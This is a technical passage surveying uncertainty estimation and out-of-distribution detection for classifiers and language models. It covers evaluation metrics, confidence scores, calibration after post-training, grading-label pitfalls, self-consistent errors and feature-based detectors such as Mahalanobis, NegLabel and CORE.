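A random signal has a PRR of 0, and a perfect signal has a PRR of 1. *ReDAct* (2026) stops the calculation once half the answers have been rejected, so that heavy rejection doesn't inflate the result. On the ten labels, stopping there gives a PRR of 0.47, whereas continuing to 90% rejection would give 0.60. A PRR is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states its cut-off.

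The table gives all six measures for the original confidences, for the same confidences squared, and for a classifier that assigns 70% to everything.

| Measure | Original | Squared | Always 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| False-positive rate at 95% acceptance | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| ECE, five bins | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Brier score | 0.171 | 0.172 | 0.210 |
| Accuracy at 80% coverage | 75% | 75% | 70% |
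| PRR, up to 50% rejection | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

Squaring lowers every confidence but keeps the order, so the four measures that depend only on order stay the same. Mean confidence falls from 79% to 66%, going from above the 70% accuracy to below it, and the ECE gets worse. The Brier score hardly changes because the smaller penalties on wrong labels almost cancel the larger penalties on right ones.

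Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, because it doesn't measure whether confidence matches accuracy. That objection is fair when a person reads the confidence directly, but for an automatic warning the order of the confidences matters more. A builder with some labelled examples can rescale badly calibrated confidences afterwards, usually with temperature scaling, but no rescaling that preserves their order will improve the AUROC.

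Comparing models by ECE or Brier score is also risky. Suppose two models assign 90% to every answer, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.30 and their Brier scores 0.17 and 0.33, although neither model's confidence helps a user distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, found this effect across several model families, with a correlation of −0.67 between differences in accuracy and differences in ECE. When they compared two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, the model that had looked better calibrated often looked worse.

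### Scores from a single answer

The cheapest scores use numbers that the model computes anyway. For a classifier, the top-class probability is the obvious choice. Entropy also takes the other classes into account:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

The probabilities 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 from the earlier example have an entropy of 0.64 bits, out of a possible 1.58 for three breeds. Both scores start from softmax probabilities, which lose the overall size of the logits. The energy score works on the logits directly:

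$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The energy score is −5.14 for logits of 5, 3 and 1, but 4.86 for logits of −5, −7 and −9. A high energy suggests an unfamiliar input, since no class received much support. The maximum logit, the largest $z_k$, preserves the same kind of information.

That information does not always help. Liang and colleagues studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that familiar and unfamiliar images often had similar average logits, but familiar images tended to have one high logit and lower ones for the other classes. They say the top-class probability generally separates the two groups better than the maximum logit. Their score, LogitGap, averages the differences between the largest logit and the next few, and they report that it beat the existing scores on several image collections.

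For a language model, the simplest score is the sequence probability. Because it is a product of numbers below one, longer answers score lower even if the model is equally sure of every token. Five tokens at 0.95 each give 0.77, and twenty give 0.36. The usual correction for an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$ is the geometric mean:

$$p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$$

The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.95 for both answers. Perplexity, another common score, is its inverse. But averaging can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If a twenty-token answer contains a date at 0.30 and every other token is at 0.99, the geometric mean is still 0.93. The minimum token probability would be 0.30, although an unusual choice of words also lowers that score.

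Token probabilities also depend on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer and its correctness label fixed and changed only the prompt used to measure the answer's probability. Across five open models and four question sets, the average AUROC was 0.568 with the bare question and 0.757 with the prompt that had produced the answer. The confidence that the models stated in words scored 0.702, so the prompt determined which kind of score did better. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt. Builders should therefore record the probabilities while the model generates the answer, instead of scoring the text later under a different prompt.

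### Scores from repeated answers and direct questions

A model that is guessing may give a different answer each time. Agreement scores sample several answers to the same question and measure how often they match. These scores need only the model's text output, so they work on closed models. Comparing strings is enough for short answers such as numbers, but not for sentences, which can differ in wording and still mean the same thing.

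Semantic entropy deals with this by measuring how much the answers vary in meaning. Suppose someone asks a language model where the Leonberger, a large dog breed, comes from.

1. The model answers five times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens: "Germany", "It's a German breed", "It comes from Germany", "Switzerland" and "It's a Swiss breed".
2. An entailment model, which judges whether one statement implies another, compares each pair of answers in both directions.
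3. Answers that imply each other go into the same cluster. Here there are two, with three answers and two answers.
4. Each cluster gets a probability. The simplest choice is its share of the samples, 0.6 and 0.4. The usual version adds up the sequence probabilities of the answers in each cluster and rescales the totals to sum to one.
5. The score is the entropy of these probabilities, which is 0.97 bits.

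Counting the five answers as different would have given an entropy of 2.32 bits, most of it due to wording. The entropy would have been zero if all five had meant "Germany". The method requires more than one extra call, because even five answers make ten pairs and need twenty entailment checks.

The third option is to ask the model to state its confidence, either by giving a percentage or by choosing a phrase such as "somewhat high". A variant called P(True) shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence score.

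A model's stated confidence depends partly on whether the answer is presented as its own or the user's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed identical answers in either the model's turn of a conversation or the user's. Across six open models, confidence was higher in the model's turn by an average of 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. Moving the answer to the user's turn, which requires only a change of prompt, reduced the overconfidence. Kim and Kang found a more basic weakness. When they supplied both a correct answer and a plausible wrong one to the model, its stated confidence barely separated the two.

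| Score | Access | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability, entropy | Class or token probabilities | Almost none |
| Maximum logit, energy | Raw logits | Almost none |
| Sequence probability, least likely token | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Agreement | Text | Several more answers and a way to compare them |
| Semantic entropy | Text, plus token probabilities in the usual version | Several more answers and an entailment model |
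| Stated percentage or phrase | Text | A few more tokens or a short follow-up question |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | A short follow-up question |

### How the scores compare

*The Origins of Stochasticity* reports one of the broader recent comparisons, testing 16 scores on trivia, school mathematics and programming tasks. Four small open models answered without reasoning first. Deg and EigV had the best average ranks. Both are agreement scores that treat the sampled answers as a network, with stronger links between more similar answers. Sequence probability came next, ahead of stated confidence and P(True).

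The results behind this average vary widely. On trivia questions with Llama-3.2-3B, EigV had an AUROC of 0.84, semantic entropy 0.81, sequence probability 0.60 and a stated percentage 0.52. With Qwen3-1.7B, EigV and semantic entropy both scored 0.70 and sequence probability 0.68, a gain of 0.02 that hardly justifies the extra computation of sampling. When Qwen3-1.7B reasoned before answering, EigV rose to 0.84 and sequence probability only to 0.69.

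*The Origins of Stochasticity* also tested DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, through a text-only interface. EigV scored 0.68 on its mathematics answers, 0.57 on trivia and 0.41 on programming. Agreement was therefore no help on programming, although the test has 164 problems and a margin of error of about 0.05, so the score does not prove that higher agreement went with more errors. One likely reason is that two programs can look alike but behave differently, which a comparison of their text would miss.

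Semantic entropy varies just as much. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025), its PRR on three open models ranged from 0.13 to 0.48, depending on the model and the type of task. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured a PRR of 0.59 in one of four settings and between 0.43 and 0.44 in the other three. These results, along with Wang and Zhang's finding that none of 24 text-only methods was best throughout, rule out a universal baseline. A new add-on should beat at least sequence probability and one agreement score on its intended task.

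Answer length is another simple score that a warning signal must beat. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that output length alone reached an AUROC of 0.965 on one benchmark. An add-on could appear to detect errors on that benchmark while doing little more than measuring length.

Most of these tests used open models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the rankings may not carry over. Outsiders often cannot get the commercial models' token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, though they say they may have missed isolated cases.

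### What post-training does to confidence

After pretraining, developers use post-training to turn a model that continues text into one that follows instructions and answers questions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open models before and after this step on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They calculated ECE from the probabilities each model gave to all four options.

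After post-training, accuracy rose by about five points on average, but ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.22. The increase in ECE was small for Llama 3.1 70B (0.06 to 0.11) and very large for Gemma 3 4B (0.06 to 0.42). To find the cause, the researchers also ran the post-trained models without the chat format. Most of the increase in ECE remained, so the training itself is mainly responsible and the chat format adds a little.

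Training for reasoning can have a similar effect. Developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when an automatic check confirms its final answer. A lucky guess earns as much as a justified answer, the same incentive that Kalai and colleagues criticised in benchmarks. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, write that this training can severely damage calibration. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that the damage is substantial on tasks unlike the training tasks, and that adding a reward for calibration repairs it without reducing accuracy. But Lee and Lee argue that earlier methods that reward calibration leave models overconfident on unfamiliar data and somewhat weaken their reasoning.

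Confidence scores that are poorly calibrated after post-training may still rank correct answers above wrong ones. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of post-training on mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning produced the most reliable confidence for choosing among several finished answers, while fine-tuning on worked examples gave the best signal for deciding when to stop reasoning early. A score that worked on one version of a model therefore needs retesting on the next, even if the two versions are equally accurate.

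### Who decides that an answer is right

All six measures need each answer to be labeled right or wrong. This is simple when the answer is a breed or a multiple-choice option. For free text, researchers need an automatic rule, and these rules make mistakes. Exact match accepts only the reference wording. ROUGE, a family of overlap measures, counts the words an answer shares with the reference, and an answer is marked right if its score is above some threshold. Other rules use a model trained to check whether one text supports another, or use a language model as a judge.

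Random labelling mistakes do limited harm. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that flipping each label with probability $p$ pulls every score towards 0.5:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = \text{AUROC} \cdot (1 - 2p) + p$$

With 10% of labels flipped, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. The better score stays ahead. (The formula is exact when right and wrong answers are equally common.)

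Grading mistakes that correlate with the score are more harmful. Suppose the ten answers came from a language model, and exact match marked the right answer at 0.60 as wrong because it was a full sentence and the reference was one word. There would then be six answers marked right and four marked wrong, and the AUROC would rise from 0.76 to 0.88 although the signal had not improved. Sequence probability is especially likely to get an inflated AUROC this way, because it assigns low confidence to long answers and word-overlap rules tend to mark long answers wrong.

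In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) evaluated eight scores with seven labelling rules on four models and four datasets. The ranking of the scores changed with the rule. Answer length alone was competitive under rules based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last when a language model judged the answers. The researchers also had people check 450 answers, and language-model judges, including one built to check texts against each other, agreed best with the people's judgements.

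A researcher could exploit this freedom, even without meaning to. Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each score finished in the top three across their question sets, first using the average of several language-model judges and then using whichever rule suited the score best. The share rose from 12.5% to 50% for the least likely token and from 12.5% to 44% for perplexity.

The verdicts of language-model judges also vary with the model, the prompt and the random sampling. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a measured AUROC reached 0.04, and using four different judges roughly halved it. A published lead of two or three points is therefore weak evidence if it rests on one judge. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model to judge the answers and to produce the uncertainty score, because its errors would then affect both. Mathematics and code tasks avoid much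 of the problem because a program can check the result.

### Errors that look like right answers

Even with perfect labels, one kind of error defeats most of these scores. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer, in meaning, every time. They took each model's most likely answer and 15 random samples, and counted the error as self-consistent only if all 16 agreed. They then measured how well different scores separated these errors from right answers, and did the same for errors that varied between samples. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the AUROCs were:

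| Score | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |

Semantic entropy goes from best to worst because when all the samples agree, they form one cluster and the entropy is zero, the lowest possible value. No right answer can score lower, so the method can at best tie, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Sequence probability has a related problem. A model repeats an answer because it assigns that answer most of the probability, so the answer will usually look confident too. P(True) did somewhat better in other tests, reaching 0.75 on trivia questions with two of the four models, but it still relies on the model to rate an answer as false after assigning it a high probability.

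All the scores in this comparison depend on the model's own confidence in its answer. They can detect when a model is uncertain between answers, but a model that has learned something false may not be uncertain. Consistent with this, 33 models in Wunderlich's test failed the car-wash question in all ten runs. Across nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, Tan and colleagues found that errors that vary across repeated answers became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. The errors that remain in a larger model are therefore harder to catch with these scores.

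Reasoning makes errors more uniform. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so that the weights were the same in both conditions, and measured the chance that two wrong answers to a problem would coincide:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n - 1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers to the problem and $n_a$ is the number that gave the particular wrong answer $a$. If four of five wrong answers are the same, $C$ is 0.6. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, reasoning raised the larger model's average $C$ from 0.30 to 0.49. The average rose in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark. These averages are not fully comparable, because a reasoning model makes fewer mistakes and the problems it still gets wrong may be harder. But the average also rose when the comparison was limited to problems on which the model made mistakes both with and without reasoning,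 in all nine combinations that had enough of them.

Reasoning still helped overall, reducing the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14%. But a warning system's threshold may stop working when someone turns reasoning on. In the smaller model, a high probability for the answer was a sign of a correct answer with reasoning off, but of an error with reasoning on.

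Different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B made the same error just as consistently on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. A second model could therefore expose many errors that no amount of resampling from the first would reveal, though this requires running both models.

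## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a frozen model's features

Scores such as the top-class probability and energy use only a classifier's logits. Other detectors use the last hidden state, or feature vector. This vector has 2,048 numbers in ResNet-50, a common image classifier. A detector that uses the whole vector may detect that an input is unusual even when the classifier's logits look ordinary.

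### From stored features to a score

Building such a detector takes a sample of normal inputs and no retraining:

1. Run the reference images through the frozen model and save each feature vector.
2. Choose a score that compares a new vector with the saved ones.
3. Score some familiar images that were not in the reference set, and set the threshold so that 95% of them pass.
4. In use, score each new input and flag it if the score is below the threshold.

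The nearest-neighbour score is the highest cosine similarity between the new vector $z$ and any stored vector $z_i$:

$$s_{\text{NN}}(x) = \max_i \frac{z \cdot z_i}{\|z\|\,\|z_i\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Some versions use the distance to the $k$-th closest vector, so that one odd reference image can't make a strange input look familiar. The reference images need no labels.

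The Mahalanobis score measures how far a vector lies from the centre of the nearest class, relative to how much familiar vectors vary in that direction. It needs labelled reference images, from which the builder computes a mean $\mu_c$ for each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, which describes how the vectors spread around their class means:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} (z_i - \mu_c)(z_i - \mu_c)^\top$$

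$$s_{\text{MD}}(x) = -\min_c\, (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

The minus sign gives familiar inputs the higher scores, as in the nearest-neighbour method.

Suppose the breed classifier's feature vector had only two numbers, and the builder stored four beagles at (2, 4), (10, 4), (6, 3) and (6, 5). Their mean is (6, 4), and their variance is 8 along the first axis but only 0.5 along the second. Two new photographs, at (9, 4) and (6, 7), both lie three units from the mean. The first has a squared Mahalanobis distance of $3^2/8 = 1.1$ and the second has $3^2/0.5 = 18$, because the stored beagles vary much more along the first axis than along the second. The nearest-neighbour score also ranks the second photograph as less familiar, since its cosine similarity to the closest stored beagle is 0.986, compared with 0.999 for the first.

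Each score has a weakness. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a vector at (60, 70) would score the same as the one at (6, 7). The Mahalanobis score treats each class as a single cloud. If beagle puppies and adult beagles formed two separate clouds, the class mean could fall in the empty space between them, and an unfamiliar image at that mean would get a perfect score. The nearest-neighbour method would avoid that error, but it has to keep every reference vector. Storing ResNet-50 vectors for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes about 10 GB.

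The relative Mahalanobis score is a variant that also fits a single Gaussian to all the reference data, regardless of class, and subtracts the distance to it from the distance to the nearest class. Variation unrelated to class affects both distances, so it largely cancels. *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues, 2023) found that this raised AUROC by almost 0.11 on average across four tests with a large image-text model.

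### Comparing images with words

CLIP, the model in those tests, has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a photograph and its caption get similar vectors. A builder can therefore describe the familiar classes by name, without any reference images.

MCM (maximum concept matching), which Ming and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares the image vector $z$ with the text vector $r_k$ of each of the $K$ class names. It turns the similarities into probabilities and takes the largest:

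$$s_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_{k \le K} \frac{e^{z \cdot r_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z \cdot r_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the probabilities respond to small differences in similarity. NegLabel, a 2024 method by Jiang and colleagues, adds $L$ negative labels, which are words from a dictionary-like database that differ in meaning from every class name. Its score is the share of probability that stays on the real classes:

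$$s_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z \cdot r_k/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K+L} e^{z \cdot r_k/\tau}}$$

A photograph of a teapot might have similarities of 0.18, 0.17 and 0.17 to the class names "husky", "beagle" and "terrier". At a temperature of 0.01, MCM gives it a score of 0.58. If "teapot" is among the negative labels and has a similarity of 0.30, NegLabel gives it a score of almost zero. A photograph of a coyote is harder to detect because it looks more like the three breeds. With similarities of 0.27, 0.22 and 0.21, it scores 0.99 under MCM, and adding "teapot" as a negative label hardly changes the score under NegLabel. Adding "coyote", with a similarity of 0.29, would lower it to 0.12. However, NegLabel selects words unlike the class names, so it may well leave "coyote" out.

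Adaloglou and colleagues proposed pseudo-label probing for builders who have class names and unlabelled images. CLIP assigns each reference image the class name closest to it. The builder then trains a linear probe on the image features to predict these labels, and computes the energy or relative Mahalanobis score from the probe's outputs. The table gives AUROCs for the largest CLIP model they tested, on two sets of near-OOD images. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and NINCO contains 5,879 images that people checked to make sure none belonged to an ImageNet class.

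| Score | Reference data | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | ImageNet against NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Unlabelled images | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Mahalanobis | Labelled images | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Labelled images | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| MCM | Class names | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Pseudo-label probing, energy | Unlabelled images and class names | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Probe trained on true labels, energy | Labelled images | 0.96 | 0.90 |

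True labels therefore add little to what CLIP supplies by itself, at least when the model is large. With a small CLIP model, pseudo-label probing reached only 0.76 on NINCO, and on a collection of scenes it did worse than MCM. The image collections can also distort such results. According to a study cited by Adaloglou and colleagues, 59.5% of Places, a popular "foreign" collection, overlaps with ImageNet's classes. A detector is penalized for correctly accepting those images, so Adaloglou and colleagues left Places out of their main comparison.

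### Correcting for the gap between text and images

CLIP places images and text in the same space, but in somewhat different regions of it. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that the text vector for "beagle" is therefore a poor stand-in for the centre of the beagle photographs. They show that the best possible class vectors $w_k^*$, learned from labelled images, are always weighted combinations of image vectors. Any part of a text vector $r_k$ outside the space $S$ of such combinations is wasted, which gives a minimum total error:

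$$\sum_k \|r_k - w_k^*\|^2 \;\ge\; \sum_k 2\left(1 - \|\text{Proj}_S(r_k)\|\right)$$

Each text vector $r_k$ has length 1, and $\text{Proj}_S(r_k)$ is the part of it that lies within $S$. If that part has length 0.8, the class contributes an error of at least 0.4. The bound is zero if the image vectors together cover every direction, which may happen in a large and varied collection. The measured results therefore support the correction more than the theorem does.

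The correction learns better vectors while the system is in use. It starts with the text vectors for the class names and 10,000 negative labels, and computes the NegLabel score for each new image. If the score is at least 0.95, it treats the image as familiar and moves the class vectors to fit it. If the score is at most 0.05, it treats the image as unfamiliar and adjusts the negative vectors. Scores in between leave the vectors unchanged. The updates get smaller as more images arrive, and the final score uses the NegLabel formula with the learned vectors.

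This needs no labels, but it depends on the images the system receives. A deployed classifier may rarely receive unfamiliar images to learn from, although a benchmark supplies plenty. A coyote that NegLabel scores above 0.95 would also shift the class vectors in the wrong direction. Because the score keeps changing, a threshold that passed 95% of familiar images at the start may not do so a month later.

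### Near and far results, and what they mean in use

OpenOOD is a benchmark suite that separates near-OOD from far-OOD images. Hu and colleagues report the following results for a small CLIP model, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the familiar data. The second figure in each pair is the false-positive rate, the share of unfamiliar images that pass as familiar when the detector accepts 95% of familiar images.

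| Detector | Near-OOD: AUROC | Near-OOD: wrongly accepted | Far-OOD: AUROC | Far-OOD: wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.60 | 79.02% | 0.85 | 68.54% |
| NegLabel | 0.75 | 69.45% | 0.95 | 23.73% |
| Correction by Hu and colleagues | 0.86 | 52.86% | 0.98 | 13.22% |

Negative labels help much more with far-OOD images than with near-OOD ones, as expected from the teapot example. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, they improved far-OOD detection from 0.76 to 0.90 and left near-OOD detection at 0.71. The correction improved near-OOD detection the most on both benchmarks, but on ImageNet it still accepted more than half of the near-OOD images as familiar. Averaging the near and far results would hide this weakness.

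These rates also say little about how many warnings will be correct, because that depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 10,000 images include 100 near-OOD ones, and the builder uses NegLabel. It accepts 69.45% of the 100, so it catches about 31. The threshold also rejects 5% of the 9,900 familiar images, which adds 495 false alarms. Only 31 of 526 warnings, or 6%, are correct. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of unfamiliar inputs and $f$ the share of them that the detector accepts, the proportion of correct warnings is

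$$\frac{\pi(1-f)}{\pi(1-f) + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

NegLabel would catch 76 of 100 far-OOD images, and 13% of its warnings would be correct. The correction would catch 47 of 100 near-OOD images, and 9% of its warnings would be correct. Even a detector that caught all 100 would reach only 17%, because the chosen threshold would still produce 495 false alarms. A detector that caught 31 images could reject only about 0.3% of familiar images if half its warnings were to be correct.

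If half of the inputs were unfamiliar, 86% of NegLabel's warnings would be correct. AUROC would be the same in both cases because it does not depend on how often each kind of input occurs. A builder therefore has to estimate how often unfamiliar inputs will arrive before deciding whether a person can check every warning.

### Atypical features and foreign sources

Better scores may not be able to remove the near-OOD errors. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual detectors measure the wrong thing. Feature-based methods measure whether an input produces unusual features, and logit-based methods measure whether the model is unsure which familiar label to assign. Neither measures whether the input came from a different source, and training a classifier only on familiar classes does not require it to learn the features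 needed to tell.

Their simplest demonstration uses a small network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs. The network hadn't needed to learn what separates cats from dogs to tell cats from airplanes, so the dogs' features almost exactly overlapped the cats'. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing.

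To measure the problem in larger models, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images. They call it an oracle because a real detector never has examples of the foreign images in advance. They count the oracle's mistakes as errors that no feature-based detector could avoid. Their hardest test set was ImageNet-OOD, which contains classes outside ImageNet's thousand. The oracle's error on this set was more than 5% even with features from the largest model they tried, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, which was trained on internet-scale image data.

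Most detectors do much worse than the oracle, mainly because of irrelevant features. The researchers looked for the directions in feature space that best separated ImageNet from one foreign collection. A Mahalanobis score that used only those directions improved by more than ten points on average across four models. But those directions made detection worse on other collections, so a builder can't choose the right ones in advance without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive.

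Logits have a different problem, because a model can be unsure about an image that is familiar. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one correct label, and logit-based scores separated these from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also often confident about pictures of stripes, which belong to none of the classes, and the scores detected those pictures no better than chance.

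A better model of the familiar data would not solve the problem either. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An input at 2 and an input at −2 are equally far from the familiar centre, so the Mahalanobis score treats them the same. The probability that an input is foreign also depends on how likely a foreign source is to produce it:

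$$P(\text{foreign} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(x) + (1-\pi)\, p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

If both sources are equally common, this probability is 88% at 2 and about 0.2% at −2. Even unlimited familiar data does not determine $p_{\text{out}}$, the distribution of foreign inputs.

Training a network with examples of foreign inputs helps it detect others, but only those like the examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. It assigned bottles and cans to the third class but failed to recognise hamsters and mice as foreign.

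The best reply is that pretraining is broad. A network that has seen only airplanes, cats and trucks can ignore the difference between cats and dogs, but a model trained on millions of varied images has probably learned that difference for other reasons. Li and colleagues concede that broad pretraining generally helps. With the maximum logit as the score, a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet accepted 80% of their ImageNet-OOD images at the usual threshold, while DINOv2 ViT-G/14 accepted 45%. They also found a jump in performance among models whose pretraining data included the collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn. This overlap contaminates a test of whether a model can recognise something entirely new, but it is an advantage for a builder, because the coyote only has to be missing from the list of breeds, and it helps if the model has seen coyotes before.

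The oracle's result is also more favorable to the detectors than the argument's title suggests. Its 5% error means that a broad model's features contain most of the information needed to tell foreign images from familiar ones. A linear oracle may understate this, because a more flexible classifier could find differences that it misses. The remaining difficulty is choosing the right comparison without knowing what inputs will arrive. NegLabel attempts this roughly by listing alternatives to the familiar classes. Its weak near-OOD results are consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that the alternatives have to resemble the inputs that arrive.

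However, even a very large model with broad pretraining can give plainly foreign images familiar features. Adaloglou and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images so that their CLIP features moved towards those of CIFAR-100 images, and smoothed the changes to make them harder to see. On the largest CLIP model, the nearest-neighbour AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.56. Ordinary photographs are unlikely to contain such alterations, but the argument is right that unusual features are only a proxy for a foreign source. How good a proxy they are depends on the model and the foreign inputs, so a builder has to measure this on inputs like those expected in use.

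### CORE: using what the classifier ignores

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, start from a practical complaint, that a score which does best with one model often does badly with another. Their explanation is that feature-based scores mix two signals, the classifier's confidence and the input's resemblance to its class. They separate the two by splitting the feature vector $z$ along $w$, the final layer's weights for the predicted class:

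$$z_\parallel = \frac{z \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w, \qquad z_\perp = z - z_\parallel$$

The logit for the predicted class depends only on $z_\parallel$. The remainder, $z_\perp$, has no effect on that logit, but Yang and colleagues found that it tends to point in a similar direction for genuine members of a class. From a few labelled images of each class, they compute the average direction $\mu_\perp$ and measure how closely a new input matches it:

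$$s_{\text{mem}}(x) = \cos(z_\perp, \mu_\perp)$$

Suppose the weights for "husky" are (1, 0, 0) and the average remainder for huskies points along (0, 1, 0). A husky at (5, 2, 0.5) and a coyote at (5, −0.5, 2) both get a logit of 5. Their remainders have cosine similarities of 0.97 and −0.24 with the average husky remainder, so cosine similarity separates them. CORE puts the cosine similarity and the energy score on a common scale and adds them.

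CORE had the highest average AUROC of 17 methods across five combinations of model and familiar data (0.849, against 0.836 for the runner-up), and ranked first in three of the five. On one vision transformer, CORE's AUROC fell by less than 0.01 when the reference set shrank from all of ImageNet's training images to about 13 per class, while the nearest-neighbour method's fell from 0.78 to 0.45, which is worse than guessing.

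The gain over energy alone depends on the setting. On ImageNet with Swin-B, another transformer, CORE averaged 0.89 on near-OOD data and 0.92 on far-OOD data, compared with 0.82 and 0.85 for energy. On CIFAR-100 with a small network, CORE did better than energy on far-OOD data (0.83 versus 0.81) but slightly worse on near-OOD data (0.78 versus 0.80). Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method weakens when foreign classes are extremely close to familiar ones.

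They go too far when they also describe the failures of the two signals as approximately independent because the two parts of the vector are at right angles. The energy score uses the logits of all the classes, and the weights of the other classes can overlap with $z_\perp$. In the two cases they plotted, the signals had correlations of 0.30 and 0.40, low enough to make adding them worthwhile. CORE therefore makes better use of the information in the features and may reduce the harm from irrelevant ones. It can't help with the dogs that looked like cats, because if two whole vectors coincide, their remainders do too.

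### What counts as unfamiliar text

The same scores can be applied to text, since a language model also produces hidden states. Li and colleagues tested logit-based scores on BART, a language model already fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. At the usual threshold, the scores classified as familiar 95–96% of sentence pairs drawn from image captions and 83–88% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia.

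These failures are less alarming than they look, because the caption pairs have the same three labels as BART's fine-tuning data. The shift is mainly one of style, so the model may still answer correctly, and a detector that flagged every caption would then produce mostly needless warnings. The fine-tuning data were also a single public dataset, which made it clear which text was familiar. Tests of generative models lack this advantage.

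For a model that answers open questions, the training distribution is much harder to define. Companies rarely publish the pretraining text, and it covers so many languages, subjects and styles that almost any question resembles something in it. There is usually no fixed list of classes either, so someone has to define categories before MCM or the class-based Mahalanobis score can compare an input with them.

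Even with the full data, the builder would have to decide which differences matter. Li and colleagues give the example of a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. A model of how often each breed occurs would typically rate any dog as about 100 times more unusual than any cat. But if the aim is to detect other animals, both are familiar. Text raises many such choices, such as whether a medical question in Portuguese is new to a system that has seen medical questions in English and recipes in Portuguese.

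The practical solution is to collect reference inputs for the intended use, such as a few thousand questions that a hospital's assistant should handle, and to flag anything unlike them. The builder must also choose how to turn the hidden states of many tokens into one vector, for example by averaging them or using only the last. The resulting detector can show that a question falls outside the assistant's intended use, but not that the question is new to the underlying model. The assistant can also still give a false answer to a familiar question.

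### Satellite images: SHRUG-FM

Earth observation is an easier case, because some developers publish their pretraining images and each image has a known location. Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues (2025), in *SHRUG-FM*, built a warning system around a small vision transformer that had learned from satellite images of 250,000 places. They trained further networks on its features to map burned land, floods and landslides. The system combines signals from three stages:

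- From the input, it takes facts such as elevation and land cover and ranks them against the pretraining data. It also estimates how many pretraining images came from nearby places.
- From the features, it measures how far the image lies from the pretraining data.
- From the output, it measures how much an ensemble, a group of separately trained mapping networks, disagrees about the map.

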